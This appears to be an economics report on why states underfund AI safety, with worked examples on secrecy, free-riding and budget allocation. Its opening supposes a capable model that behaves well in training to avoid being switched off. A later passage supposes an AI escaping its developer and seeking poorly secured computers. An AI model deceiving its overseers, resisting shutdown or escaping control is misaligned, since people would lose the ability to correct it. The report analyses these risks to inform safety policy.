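Shulman and Thornley describe an experiment that illustrates one of the problems. Researchers placed a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level and trained a model to collect it. When they moved the coin, the model could still find its way around, but it kept heading for the far right. It had learned the wrong goal, even though that goal had earned full marks in training. The mistake was harmless in a game, but a much more capable system with the wrong goal might learn that it can't reach that goal if people switch it off, and so behave well in training until nobody can stop it.

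A reliable way to prevent such mistakes would help anyone who trains models similarly. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that companies do too little safety research because they must pay large fixed costs upfront, while much of the benefit goes to others.

### Three layers of benefit

In their report, Blomquist and colleagues argue that safety knowledge is non-rivalrous and may even become more valuable as more people contribute to it. Excluding people from it is hard, because AI researchers have traditionally posted their papers and code online for anyone to use. The report's 16 authors include researchers at two Chinese universities and at American and European institutions, though not all of them endorse every point in it.

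A published alignment method doesn't make anyone safer until a developer applies it. Applying it takes computing power and skilled staff, which are both rivalrous and excludable. Blomquist and colleagues note that the necessary expertise is concentrated in a few institutions and regions. A country without AI developers may therefore have access to every alignment paper but depend on foreign companies to use the research.

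The reduction in risk from alignment research is a global public good even if the method is secret. If a laboratory tells nobody about its method but uses it to prevent one of its own models from causing a global catastrophe, people in every country are safer, including those whose governments wanted the method and couldn't get it. Blomquist and colleagues similarly argue that competition between states may make particular safety tools excludable without necessarily making safety itself excludable.

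Even a temporary restriction can delay a method until it is too late to prevent harm, for example if a government withholds it for two years and a foreign developer builds a dangerous system after one.

### Safety work that also improves AI

Governments have more reason to withhold a result if it also makes AI more powerful. Blomquist and colleagues call this overlap the "safety-capability paradox" and sort safety work by how easily researchers can avoid it:

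| Easier to separate from making AI more capable | Harder to separate |
|---|---|
| Tools that detect harmful or discriminatory output | Technical alignment research |
| Protocols for testing safety | Tests that require sophisticated AI reasoning |
| Plans for responding to incidents | Making systems more reliable |
| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | Supervising AI systems as they grow more capable |

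Alignment research is among the spending that benefits everyone. One well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a safety technique that also improves performance.

Alignment techniques that also make a model more useful are mixed goods, because they give the developer a better product to sell and may give everyone safer AI. Companies will therefore fund some alignment research themselves, and a government that funds the same work may only replace their spending. Public money probably adds more when it funds methods that make a model safer but no more useful to customers. A budget label doesn't show which kind of work the money funds, since developers can describe ordinary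 product improvements as safety work, a practice known as "safety-washing".

A government that treats all safety research as common property could also reduce private spending. Blomquist and colleagues warn that companies may invest less if others expect them to share the results of research they alone pay for.

### The comparison with asteroid defence

If one discovery could make AI safe for everyone, a single large country might pay for it. AI Impacts made roughly this argument in 2016 about the technical problems of giving a highly advanced AI system the right values and keeping it under control. It compared them to asteroid defence, which one country can often provide in its own interest.

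The argument assumed that countries weren't racing and that governments led AI development. Companies lead it today, so a government that pays for a discovery usually has to persuade or require them to use it. It can require this by law at home, but it has much less power over laboratories abroad.

A deeper problem with the asteroid comparison is that deflecting an asteroid protects everyone whatever other countries do, while an alignment method reduces the risk only from systems whose developers use it. Discovering a method may therefore take just one successful effort, but its use is closer to a weakest-link good. Blomquist and colleagues similarly suggest that a breakthrough in proving mathematically that a system meets its specification could be a single best effort, but point out that unsafe development in any country could endanger all the others.

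A country can use alignment research to protect its residents from a foreign AI system only by making that system safer, which requires the foreign developer's help. The polio vaccine, which an American foundation helped to develop for Americans, is not a close parallel, because it protected vaccinated Americans even if people abroad went without it.

Some developers will refuse to use an alignment method if it makes their models slower, weaker or more expensive. These may include the developers most likely to release a dangerous system. Shulman and Thornley point out that such developers are the ones who most underestimate the danger, so they have little reason to pay for a remedy.

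A cheap safety method can reduce foreign risk more than a more effective but expensive one if more developers adopt it. Suppose an expensive method removes 90 percent of the risk from any system that uses it, but the developers who adopt it account for only 20 percent of the foreign risk. The method then cuts foreign risk by 18 percent. A cheap method that removes only half the risk, but is adopted by developers who account for 60 percent of it, cuts foreign risk by 30 percent. A self-interested state that fears foreign systems therefore has reason to fund research on lowering the cost of safety methods, even if most of the companies that save money are abroad.

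### The price of secrecy

A government that withholds an alignment method from other countries may make its own residents less safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a global AI catastrophe this decade is 1 percent, with 0.4 percentage points coming from developers in the funding country and 0.6 from foreign developers. Suppose also that a new method halves the risk from any system that uses it, and that the government can make its own developers adopt it.

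| What happens to the method | Cut in risk from home systems | Cut in risk from foreign systems | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government keeps it secret | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| The government publishes it, and developers behind half the foreign risk adopt it | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| The government publishes it, and all developers adopt it | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Because the catastrophe would be global, the total reduction in risk is the same for residents of every country. The funding country's own residents therefore lose between 0.15 and 0.3 points of protection if the method is kept secret. They would lose none if all the danger came from domestic systems, and all of it if the danger came entirely from abroad.

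Publication can backfire if the method also helps foreign developers build more powerful systems. Let *g* be the fraction by which this raises the foreign risk, *a* the share of that risk that comes from developers who adopt the method, and *e* the fraction of the risk that the method removes from their systems. Publication makes the country safer only if

(1 + *g*)(1 − *a*·*e*) < 1

If adopters account for half of the foreign risk and the method removes half of their share, *a*·*e* is 0.25. Publication then helps unless the boost to foreign capabilities raises the foreign risk by more than a third. If adopters account for only a tenth, a rise of about 5 percent cancels the benefit. The case for sharing an entangled result therefore depends heavily on whether its readers will use it for safety.

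The United States faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons. According to Bucknall and colleagues, in the early 1960s it shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a warhead without authorisation. An accidental Soviet launch could have killed Americans, so safer Soviet weapons were in the American interest. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

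RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses this case to suggest that the United States may again want to protect itself by making a competitor safer. An alignment method may be harder to share, though, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful to an army, whereas a lock on a warhead doesn't increase its explosive power.

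### What rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which working with a rival on AI safety could go wrong. The work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than it helps the country that shares. It could expose secrets about other technology, such as the weak points of a power grid. It could also let the rival do harm directly, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that the two countries build together. They compare four areas of work on this basis:

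| Area | Reason to cooperate | Main concern | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems and data centres | Both sides are more likely to trust methods they develop together | Inspectors could learn about hardware and security, and a hidden flaw could let one side fake compliance | Less difficult |
| Safety protocols, such as rules for reporting incidents | They mostly write down what both sides already know | Countries may promote standards that favour their own companies | Less difficult |
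| Shared computing and research software | Researchers can build on each other's work | A rival could use them to develop harmful systems | More difficult |
| Tests of AI systems | Countries can compare results, as Britain and the United States already do | Tests for biological or nuclear dangers can involve state secrets | More difficult |

Bucknall and colleagues suggest reducing the danger of backdoors by developing verification tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. They don't consider the benefits of cooperation in each area, so a difficult area could still be the most valuable.

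Bucknall and colleagues' comparison doesn't include methods for training an AI system to have the right goals. Publishing a finished method avoids some of the dangers of joint work, because the rival's researchers never enter the laboratory or touch unfinished code. The main remaining concern is whether the method would make AI more capable. A better shutdown mechanism is probably safe to publish, but a government would want to look more closely at a technique that lets models plan more reliably over long tasks. Bucknall and colleagues mention one technique they think a state could share, which reliably makes an AI system less likely to copy or improve itself without human approval. They would still require that it lowers the overall risk and gives away no sensitive information.

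*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from an April 2025 conference in Singapore with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, uses the term "areas of mutual interest" for results that developers would gain from sharing even with competitors. Its examples are certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations, along with carefully defined thresholds for when a risk calls for action. The agenda compares this to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards.

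The agenda cites Bucknall and colleagues for this list, although they judged evaluations to be one of the harder areas. Both can be right, because the agenda includes only "certain" evaluations. A government could publish a test of whether a chatbot misleads its users without helping anyone do harm, but a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may have to contain the knowledge it checks for.

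RAND is more cautious, suggesting that the United States may be safer avoiding technical cooperation with China and focusing on risk management protocols or incident reporting. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists the costs and benefits of sharing different kinds of safety research as an open question.

So far, the two governments have stayed near the cautious end. In September 2026 they decided to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Roytburg calls this their first AI dialogue (2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*), though Bucknall and colleagues mention an earlier one in Geneva in May 2024. An alert system could help each country respond to an accident in the other, but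 it wouldn't give either a new way to prevent one. Each government sees the other as the obstacle to a global approach, according to ABC News (2026, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*).

Researchers have been less hesitant than governments to collaborate across borders. In the data that Bucknall and colleagues present, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the country where American AI safety researchers had the most co-authors abroad, and it stayed first. Most American papers on the subject still had no foreign co-author. But foreign developers can read published papers anyway, so a government that pays for open research shares it with rivals even without an agreement.

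### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

If foreigners receive nearly all the benefit, a self-interested state might seem to have little reason to pay. Shulman and Thornley test this for the United States by counting only American lives. They start with the cost of a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters:

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years ($ billion) |
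|---|---|
| Biological security, at the rate of the Biden administration's 2023 budget request | 176.4 |
| A network that monitors water for new pathogens | 122.4 |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | 0.8 |
| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | Up to 10 |
| AI safety and governance | Up to 10 |
| Total | 319.6 |

They round this up to "less than $400 billion" and assume that the package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe within the decade by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in four steps:

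1. A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. This is the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, and it reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk.
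4. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays everything at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years. They discount it by 7 percent a year, the highest rate that federal guidance calls for, which leaves $646 billion.

The package therefore returns at least $1.60 to Americans for every dollar spent. About 80 percent of the years of life it saves would go to people already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even without counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley also leave out all the smaller disasters the package might prevent.

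They don't separately estimate how much the AI spending would reduce the risk. But if a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to Americans, $10 billion of AI spending breaks even at a cut of about 0.0015 points, or roughly one chance in 65,000 of preventing a global catastrophe. Ord's 10 percent estimate for AI, spread evenly over the century, comes to about 1.05 percent per decade, so the programme would have to remove only about 0.15 percent of that risk to break even.

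A much smaller country gets a very different result. The table compares the United States with a country with 1 percent of its population (3.3 million people), using the same value per life for both.

| | United States | Country with 1% of the US population |
|---|---|---|
| Value to residents of a 0.1-point cut | $646 billion | $6.46 billion |
| Cut needed to repay $10 billion | 0.0015 points | 0.15 points |
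| That cut as a share of the decade's AI risk | 0.15% | 15% |
| Cut needed to repay $100 million | 0.000015 points | 0.0015 points |

Spending $10 billion would not be worthwhile for the small country unless it expected extraordinary results. A $100 million programme would need to achieve only as much as the $10 billion American one, which might be possible if nobody else were paying and the easiest discoveries had yet to be made. Once the United States has spent its $10 billion, many of those discoveries will already have been made, so the small country has good reason to free-ride.

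Foreign spending would also lower the value of the American programme, but not by enough to change the answer. Shulman and Thornley give the example of two measures against engineered diseases, each of which would halve the risk on its own. The first to be adopted removes half the original risk, so the second removes only a quarter of it. If foreign research had already halved the AI risk, the American programme would have to remove about 0.3 percent of what was left instead of 0.15 percent of the original.

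The assumed risk reductions are judgements rather than measurements. To defend the 0.1 percentage point figure, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of these worlds, and call this a low bar. Their own best guess is 0.5 points. With that estimate, plus a higher value per life and a lower discount rate, the package would return more than 20 times its cost.

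If Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is ten times too high, the American programme has to remove about 1.5 percent of that risk to break even, and the small country could never recover $10 billion, even by eliminating the risk. If alignment research mainly helps companies build powerful systems sooner, it could increase the risk, and then no spending on it would be justified. The $10 billion is a rough allowance, and even if a programme pays for itself as a whole, its last billion dollars may not be worth spending.

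The calculation can also estimate the cost of secrecy in dollars. In the invented example above, publishing the method cut the risk by at least 0.15 points more than keeping it secret. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, that difference is worth about $970 billion to Americans. A self-interested United States would then keep the method secret only if the lead that secrecy protected were worth more than that, or if publication would make foreign systems considerably more dangerous.

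Some programmes are too expensive for even the largest country to fund alone. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion programme that would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which would make sense only for a group of countries that shared the bill. A $10 billion alignment programme is well within what the United States could fund alone. If it just broke even for the United States, it would bring Americans $10 billion of benefit and people in other countries about $260 billion, counting all lives equally. More than 96 percent of the benefit would go abroad, but the United States would still recover its spending without contributions from other countries.

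## When protection at home reduces or increases shared effort

A country that has hardened its power grid has less to lose from some of the AI failures that alignment research would prevent, so protecting itself may weaken its interest in research that helps everyone. Economists have studied the same problem in climate policy, where countries can build dykes as well as cut emissions, and in counterterrorism, where guarding one country may send attackers to another.

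### Dykes and emission cuts

In climate economics, emission cuts (mitigation) slow warming for everyone, while local measures such as dykes and air conditioning (adaptation) mostly protect the country that pays for them. Each makes the other less valuable. Suppose a flood would do $100 million of damage. If emission cuts lower its yearly chance from 10 percent to 8 percent, they save the country an average of $2 million a year. If a dyke limits the damage to $40 million, the same cuts save only $800,000 a year.

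*Climate Agreements in a Mitigation-Adaptation Game* (Bayramoglu, Finus and Jacques, 2016) shows that, for any given set of countries in a climate agreement, members and outsiders alike cut emissions less if they can also adapt. This is partly sensible, because adapting, for example by building a dyke, may be the cheaper way to prevent the damage. But a self-interested state also ignores the harm to other countries when it cuts emissions less.

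### Protecting first

The order of decisions also affects how much protection countries build. If governments settle their emission cuts first, or decide on everything at once, each builds protection until the last dollar spent saves one dollar of damage at home. Heuson, Peters and colleagues (2013) explain in *Investment and Adaptation as Commitment Devices in Climate Politics* that protection built first also influences other countries' cuts. Other countries can see that a country with high dykes has less reason to cut emissions, so they expect it to do less, and they make up part of the difference themselves. Because the country benefits from their extra cuts, it builds more protection than the flood damage alone would justify.

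If two similar countries both do this, they build too many dykes and their combined emission cuts fall. Zehaie reached a similar conclusion in 2009 for countries that cooperate on emission cuts but choose their protection separately. Heuson and colleagues assume that countries don't cooperate at all, which they consider closer to actual climate politics.

A numerical example shows the size of the effect. Let *q* be a country's own emission cuts, *Q* the total cuts of two identical countries, and *x* the country's own protection. Its net benefit, in billions of dollars, is

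10*Q* − *Q*²/2 + *x*(6 − *Q*/2) − *q*²/2 − *x*²/2

The first two terms are the benefit of the cuts. The third is the benefit of protection, which shrinks as total cuts grow, and the last two are the costs of cuts and protection. Bayramoglu and colleagues use this form in one of their examples, but the numbers here are invented.

| Order of decisions | Protection per country | Total cuts | Net benefit per country ($ billion) |
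|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries decide on everything at once | 3.20 | 5.60 | 41.52 |
| Only country 1 protects itself first | 3.60 and 3.24 | 5.53 | 41.60 and 41.16 |
| Both countries protect themselves first | 3.74 | 5.42 | 41.15 |
| The countries choose what is best for both | 2.50 | 7.00 | 42.50 |

In this example, a country that protects itself first gains about $80 million and costs its neighbour about $360 million. If both protect themselves first, each ends up about $370 million worse off. But the order of decisions matters less than the failure to cooperate on emissions, which costs each country almost $1 billion.

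Heuson and colleagues find that countries can also shift the burden by investing too little in technology that would make their own emission cuts cheaper. Other countries can foresee that a country with expensive cuts will make fewer of them. When countries are similar enough, underinvestment in technology and early adaptation reinforce each other.

Early protection may not always leave the world worse off. *Adaptation, Mitigation and Risk-Taking in Climate Policy* (Auerswald, Konrad and Thum, 2011) models governments that dislike risk, but less so as their countries get richer. Extra emission cuts by one country then work much like a gift of income to the others, which become more willing to take risks and may reduce their own cuts by more than one tonne for each extra tonne. This response is stronger than any in the earlier model of contributions. Conversely, if a country commits early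 to a lot of adaptation and is expected to cut emissions less, the others may more than make up the difference. Global risk can then fall, although the others bear the cost.

Olson and Zeckhauser expected the opposite in NATO, with allies spending part of the income they saved on more defence. The conclusions differ because Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that governments buy more safety as they get richer, while Auerswald and colleagues assume that they accept more risk.

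Hasson, Löfgren and Visser tested how people choose between the two kinds of spending in an experiment published in *Ecological Economics* in 2010. Each player could pay for mitigation, which lowered the chance of a disaster for the whole group, or for adaptation, which helped only that player. Mitigation did not differ significantly between groups facing a more damaging disaster and those facing a less damaging one. Trust made cooperation more likely. The game had only one round, so nobody could protect themselves first and wait for the others to respond. It therefore provides little evidence about whether governments would use adaptation to shift the burden.

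### When one country's cuts encourage another's

Adaptation can also have the opposite effect and make countries match each other's emission cuts. When foreign countries cut more, another cut at home becomes less valuable, because those cuts have already prevented the worst of the warming. But the country also needs less protection, so it builds lower dykes, and each further cut then prevents more damage. If this second effect is stronger, the country responds to foreign cuts by making more of its own.

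Bayramoglu and colleagues derive the exact condition. Let *m* be the amount by which one more unit of total cuts directly lowers the value of the next. Let *k* be the amount by which one more unit of protection lowers the value of the next cut, and let *v* measure how quickly the net return on protection falls as the country builds more. One extra unit of foreign cuts leads the country to build *k*/*v* fewer units of protection, and each unit it doesn't build raises the value of another cut by *k*. Countries match each other's cuts if

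*k*²/*v* > *m*

This is most likely if protection can closely replace emission cuts, if governments can easily build more or less of it, and if the returns on emission cuts fall slowly. In the example above, *m* is 1 and *k*²/*v* is 0.25, so each country withdraws about 0.43 units for every extra unit abroad. If *m* were 0.25 and *k*²/*v* were 0.5, each country would add a third of a unit.

Matching makes joining a climate agreement more attractive. Outsiders usually undo part of the members' work by cutting their own emissions less. If they cut more instead, members get more for their effort. Bayramoglu and colleagues call an agreement stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider by joining. In one of their examples, a stable agreement has at most two members without adaptation, but at least three if countries can adapt and the returns meet the condition.

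Larger agreements are possible, but they were rare in one set of simulations with ten countries. All 2,620 valid cases met the condition, but in 2,616 of them the stable agreement had three members, the same number as without adaptation. In the other four, all ten countries joined. In another set, where the returns didn't meet the condition, adaptation sometimes made agreements smaller. It also reduced how much an agreement could improve on countries acting alone, even when every country joined. The countries in these models are identical, so we can learn little from them about agreements between rich and poor countries.

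### Resilience and alignment research

Domestic resilience resembles adaptation to climate change, and alignment research resembles emission cuts. But resilience can reduce the value of alignment research only for disasters that a country would survive. Suppose residents expect to lose $20 billion a year from survivable AI disasters and $100 billion from a catastrophe that nobody would survive. A research programme that removes 1 percent of both losses saves them $1.2 billion a year. If resilience has already removed 10 percent of the survivable losses, the programme still saves $1.18 billion. If there were no risk of the unsurvivable catastrophe, the same resilience would lower the programme's value by 10 percent, from $200 million to $180 million.

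This kind of crowding out should therefore be strongest where governments worry mainly about blackouts, fraud and local outbreaks. A better power grid gives a government that worries mainly about extinction no reason to spend less on alignment, although grid and alignment spending may still compete for the same money.

The matching effect also depends on resilience, and it is probably weak for AI. It requires a government to scale back its protection as foreign research makes AI safer. But most resilience measures also help against other threats, so a government would keep most of its generators and vaccine stocks even if AI became much less dangerous. If the main danger is a catastrophe that resilience can't soften, *k* is zero and there is no matching effect.

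Protecting first could shift the burden only between countries that would otherwise fund a substantial amount of alignment research. A small country with no research programme can't push work onto others by committing to do less of it. The United States or China might be able to, since grid equipment lasts for decades and other governments can see some of it. But those governments would also need capable researchers and a reason to think their research would make the first country's AI systems safer, which would depend on whether that country's developers adopted the results.

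Income may also matter. *To mitigate or to adapt* compares regions in a model where emission cuts also make later adaptation cheaper. In the model, high-income regions pay for both emission cuts and adaptation, while low-income regions only cut emissions. With AI, poorer countries might instead pay only for protection at home, because a country without specialist researchers can still buy backup generators.

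### Defence and action against terrorists

Terrorists, unlike floods, may move to another country when one strengthens its defences. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) uses two small games, each with two countries, to show how this changes the incentives. In the first, a country that strengthens its defences gains 6, but each country loses 4. The defender loses because it pays for the defences and its people abroad face a greater risk, while the other country loses because it becomes the easier target. In the second, a country that acts against the terrorists directly, for example by raiding their camps, loses 6, but each country gains 4.

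Sandler and Siqueira's *Games and Terrorism* (2008) combines these choices in a single game. The table applies Sandler's numbers to that game. Each cell lists country 1's payoff first, then country 2's.

| | Country 2 acts | Country 2 does nothing | Country 2 defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 acts** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 | −6, 6 |
| **Country 1 does nothing** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| **Country 1 defends** | 6, −6 | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

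Each country gets the most by defending, whatever the other does. So both defend and lose 2, although each would gain 2 if both acted against the terrorists. Mutual defence has the lowest combined payoff of all nine outcomes.

*Counterterrorism* (Arce and Sandler, 2005) found that governments favour defence over weakening terrorists, even when they can do both. The exception is a country that terrorists attack much more often than others, since it gains more from weakening them. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) gives an example in which American action against terrorists is worth 8 to the United States and 4 to the European Union. The United States does better by acting alone than by doing nothing, and the EU free-rides.

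The main target may still choose to defend itself instead of acting. Suppose acting brings it a benefit of 7, or a gain of 1 after costs. It will act if the only alternative is to do nothing, but if defending itself brings a gain of 2, it will choose defence. The other country then misses out on the benefit of 4 that action would have brought it, and loses another 4 from attacks deflected onto it. Defence crowds out action here only because the main target has to choose between them. With enough money and staff for both, it would do both and gain 3.

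Relative costs also influence which country acts. In *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) describe their earlier finding that a country may act against terrorists even when another could do so more cheaply, because defending itself would be even more expensive. Long borders and large investments abroad make defence expensive, which may help explain why the United States and Britain went on the offensive after the attacks of September 2001.

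Politics can also favour defence, because voters can see metal detectors but rarely see efforts to infiltrate a terrorist group. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita that Sandler and Siqueira review, governments therefore spend too much on visible measures against particular kinds of attack. The same could happen with AI, since a minister can show voters a new emergency centre more easily than an accident that alignment research prevented.

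### Too much defence or too little

When one country deflects attacks towards its neighbours, they have more reason to defend themselves. Each then spends more because the other has, which is the opposite of free-riding. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler show that this happens if the countries are similar enough. Action against terrorists has the usual free-riding problem, because when one country weakens a group, it reduces the threat to all of the countries.

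A country that moves first can limit a race to build defences. If it expects its new defences to lead other countries to build more, which would send some attacks back to it, it has reason to build fewer. But it also has reason to do less against the terrorists, hoping that other countries will do more, and the total effort against them falls.

Sharing information can worsen the race to deflect attacks onto other countries. Sandler points out that governments often share intelligence without coordinating their defences. If they learn which country terrorists would prefer to attack, each can deflect the attack more effectively, and they waste more money doing so. Warnings about AI misuse could have the same effect if they identify only the likely victim. A warning that describes a software flaw is more useful because every country can repair the flaw.

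Defence also benefits foreigners, and this benefit can be large enough that countries defend too little instead of too much. *Global terrorism* (Sandler and Siqueira, 2006) finds that countries defend too much if an attack harms only the people of the country where it takes place. If terrorism threatens a country's people and property abroad as well as at home, countries defend too little, because each ignores the foreign visitors, companies and embassies that its own defences would protect.

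The United States had good reason to care about other countries' defences. According to Sandler, 200 of the 426 international terrorist attacks in 2000 were against American interests, but none took place on American soil. Greece is an example of a host country that did too little. The group 17 November began attacking American, NATO and other foreign targets there in 1973. It carried out 146 attacks and killed 22 people before the first arrests in 2002, which followed an accidental explosion rather than good police work.

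Countries may also protect themselves too little if their security depends on others' precautions. Sandler and Siqueira's 2008 survey gives the example of Pan Am Flight 103, which was destroyed over Lockerbie in 1988 by a bomb in luggage transferred from a Malta flight. Airlines didn't rescreen transferred bags. Better screening by one airline protects passengers on connecting flights, but an airline has less reason to pay for it if other airlines may still let a bomb through. Similarly, a bank that secures its own systems may still install a compromised software update from a supplier.

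### Do attackers really move?

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from airport metal detectors, which the United States and other countries introduced in January 1973. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler show that hijackings fell sharply over the next three years, while kidnappings and other hostage-taking rose. Kidnappings caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s. Terrorists later adapted to the detectors by using plastic guns or bottles of supposedly flammable liquid.

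After American embassies strengthened their security in the 1970s and 1980s, attacks inside the compounds fell and attacks on diplomats outside them rose. In both cases, attackers changed methods or targets, but this doesn't prove that they would move to another country. There is some evidence that they would, since terrorism shifted from richer to poorer countries after the security improvements that followed September 2001. However, the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq could explain part of this shift, because they created new conflicts and targets there.

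All of this concerns physical attacks, so it is weak evidence about cybercrime. Hackers can switch to targets in another country more easily than terrorists can, because they don't have to travel or smuggle weapons. In Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's model, terrorists have fixed resources, so preventing an attack in one country frees people and money for an attack in another. But a criminal who can run the same software against thousands of networks may already be attacking everyone, and so may have less need to switch.

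Suppose a ransomware group has enough staff for 100 attacks a year, and each does $10 million of damage. One country's new defences prevent 30 attacks on its own companies, but the group uses the time to carry out 20 more abroad. The country gains $300 million and the rest of the world loses $200 million, so the home share of the $100 million net gain is 300 percent. By the stopping rule, a self-interested state would keep adding defences until another dollar of spending brought the world only about 33 cents.

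AI could reduce or increase displacement in this example. If agents take over the work and the group can attack every worthwhile target at once, preventing 30 attacks frees no capacity for attacks elsewhere, and the home share falls to 100 percent. If skilled staff still have to choose victims and negotiate ransoms, AI might help them attack targets in countries whose languages they don't speak, which would increase displacement.

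### Which AI threats resemble terrorism

The counterterrorism models fit AI misuse best when attackers choose their targets, can carry out only a limited number of attacks, and care little which country they hit. Ransomware gangs often fit this description. A spy agency that wants a particular laboratory's model weights does not, because better security there won't make it attack an unrelated target abroad instead.

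Arresting a ransomware gang, like acting against terrorists, protects all the group's potential victims. Keeping a dangerous model out of the gang's hands does the same. The comparison is less exact for alignment research, which can help a model refuse harmful requests but does nothing about criminals who use a model without safeguards. Funding such research is also unlikely to provoke revenge, whereas military action can. After the United States bombed Libya in April 1986, partly from British bases, attacks on American and British interests jumped for about three months.

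Biological attacks fit the case in which countries defend too little. If a country screens DNA orders, an attacker may turn to a supplier abroad, but the country gains little from this because a contagious disease could still reach it. Each supplier's government also ignores the benefit to people in other countries, who are most of those its screening would protect.

Shared computing services have a similar problem. If a data centre in one country runs computer systems for hospitals in twenty others, most of the harm from an attack could fall abroad. A self-interested host country would protect the data centre too little, even if it protected its own hospitals too much.

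A worldwide loss of control over AI would differ from terrorism in this respect, because no country could escape the harm by becoming a harder target, and national defences would do little to reduce it. Smaller incidents might be more like terrorism. If an AI system escaped its developer and looked for other computers to run on, it could choose those with weak security, so defending one network could send it to another.

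Defending is then no longer an option, so each country can only act against the threat or do nothing. Both would do nothing under the payoffs in the table, which assume that inaction brings no loss. Sandler and Arce point out that if inaction by both would leave each country worse off than acting alone would, one will act even if the other free-rides. Acting alone brings a loss of 2 in this version of the game, so a catastrophe that caused each country a loss of more than 2 would be enough. Which country would act remains uncertain, since each would still prefer that the other did.

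## How a self-interested state would divide its budget

To divide its budget for AI risks between programmes such as alignment research and generators, a self-interested state would compare how much the next dollar in each would benefit its own residents. As in the stopping rule, this home benefit per dollar is the world benefit of that dollar times the home share.

### A worked example

The table uses invented numbers for a large, rich state with leading AI developers. Spending includes what residents pay outside the public budget, such as a developer's testing costs, so that regulation can be compared with other kinds of spending.

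| Programme | World benefit of the next dollar | Home share | Home benefit of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | $20 | 20% | $4.00 |
| Laboratory security | $6 | 50% | $3.00 |
| Domestic resilience | $3 | 90% | $2.70 |
| Regulation of developers | $8 | 30% | $2.40 |

Alignment research ranks first because its total benefit is so large, even though 80 percent of that benefit goes abroad. If the state ranked the programmes only by the share of benefit that stays at home, alignment research would come last.

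The ranking depends heavily on the assumption that Americans receive 20 percent of the benefits of alignment research. Their share might be that high if we measured benefits by what people would pay for safety, but Americans are only about 4 percent of the world's population. If the home share were 4 percent, the next dollar of alignment research would bring residents 80 cents in benefits, and a self-interested state wouldn't spend it. Alignment research ranks first in the table only if its home share is above 15 percent, and it ranks last if the share is below 12 percent.

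The ranking applies only to the next dollar, because returns fall as spending grows. A fixed budget benefits residents most when the next dollar would benefit them equally in every programme.

Suppose the state now spends $1 billion on each of the four programmes, no other country spends anything, and doubling the spending on a programme halves the value of its next dollar. The state would then divide its $4 billion in proportion to the home benefits in the table, while the best division for the world would be in proportion to the world benefits.

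| Programme | Self-interested state ($ billion) | Best for the world ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 1.32 | 2.16 |
| Laboratory security | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Domestic resilience | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Regulation of developers | 0.79 | 0.86 |

The state spends almost three times as much on resilience as would be best for the world, and about 60 percent of what would be best on alignment research. With no limit on its budget, it would spend $2.7 billion on resilience, close to the $3 billion that would be best for the world, but only $4 billion on alignment research instead of $20 billion.

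### Changing one number at a time

The next table shows the home benefit of the next dollar in the original example and after three separate changes.

| Programme | Original example | Others also fund alignment research | Small state without developers | Most of the risk is unsurvivable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | $4.00 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $4.00 |
| Laboratory security | $3.00 | $3.00 | – | $3.00 |
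| Domestic resilience | $2.70 | $2.70 | $2.70 | $0.54 |
| Regulation of developers | $2.40 | $2.40 | – | $2.40 |

If other countries spend $1 billion on alignment research, they halve the value of the state's next dollar of alignment spending, and alignment research drops from first to last among the state's programmes. With a fixed budget of $4 billion, the state would cut its alignment spending from $1.32 billion to $0.65 billion, offsetting about 67 cents of each foreign dollar. In the earlier model, a state with no home-only benefit offset the whole dollar. The offset is smaller here because the state moves the money into its other programmes, whose returns fall as they grow. Foreign funding for alignment research therefore indirectly increases the state's spending on generators and guards.

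Action abroad can also make a programme more valuable. If other countries regulate their developers too, customers can't escape a rule by switching to a less safe foreign model. Suppose this raises the world benefit of the next dollar of regulation from $8 to $12. The home benefit then rises to $3.60, and regulation moves from last place to second. Governments have shown some interest in regulating together. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

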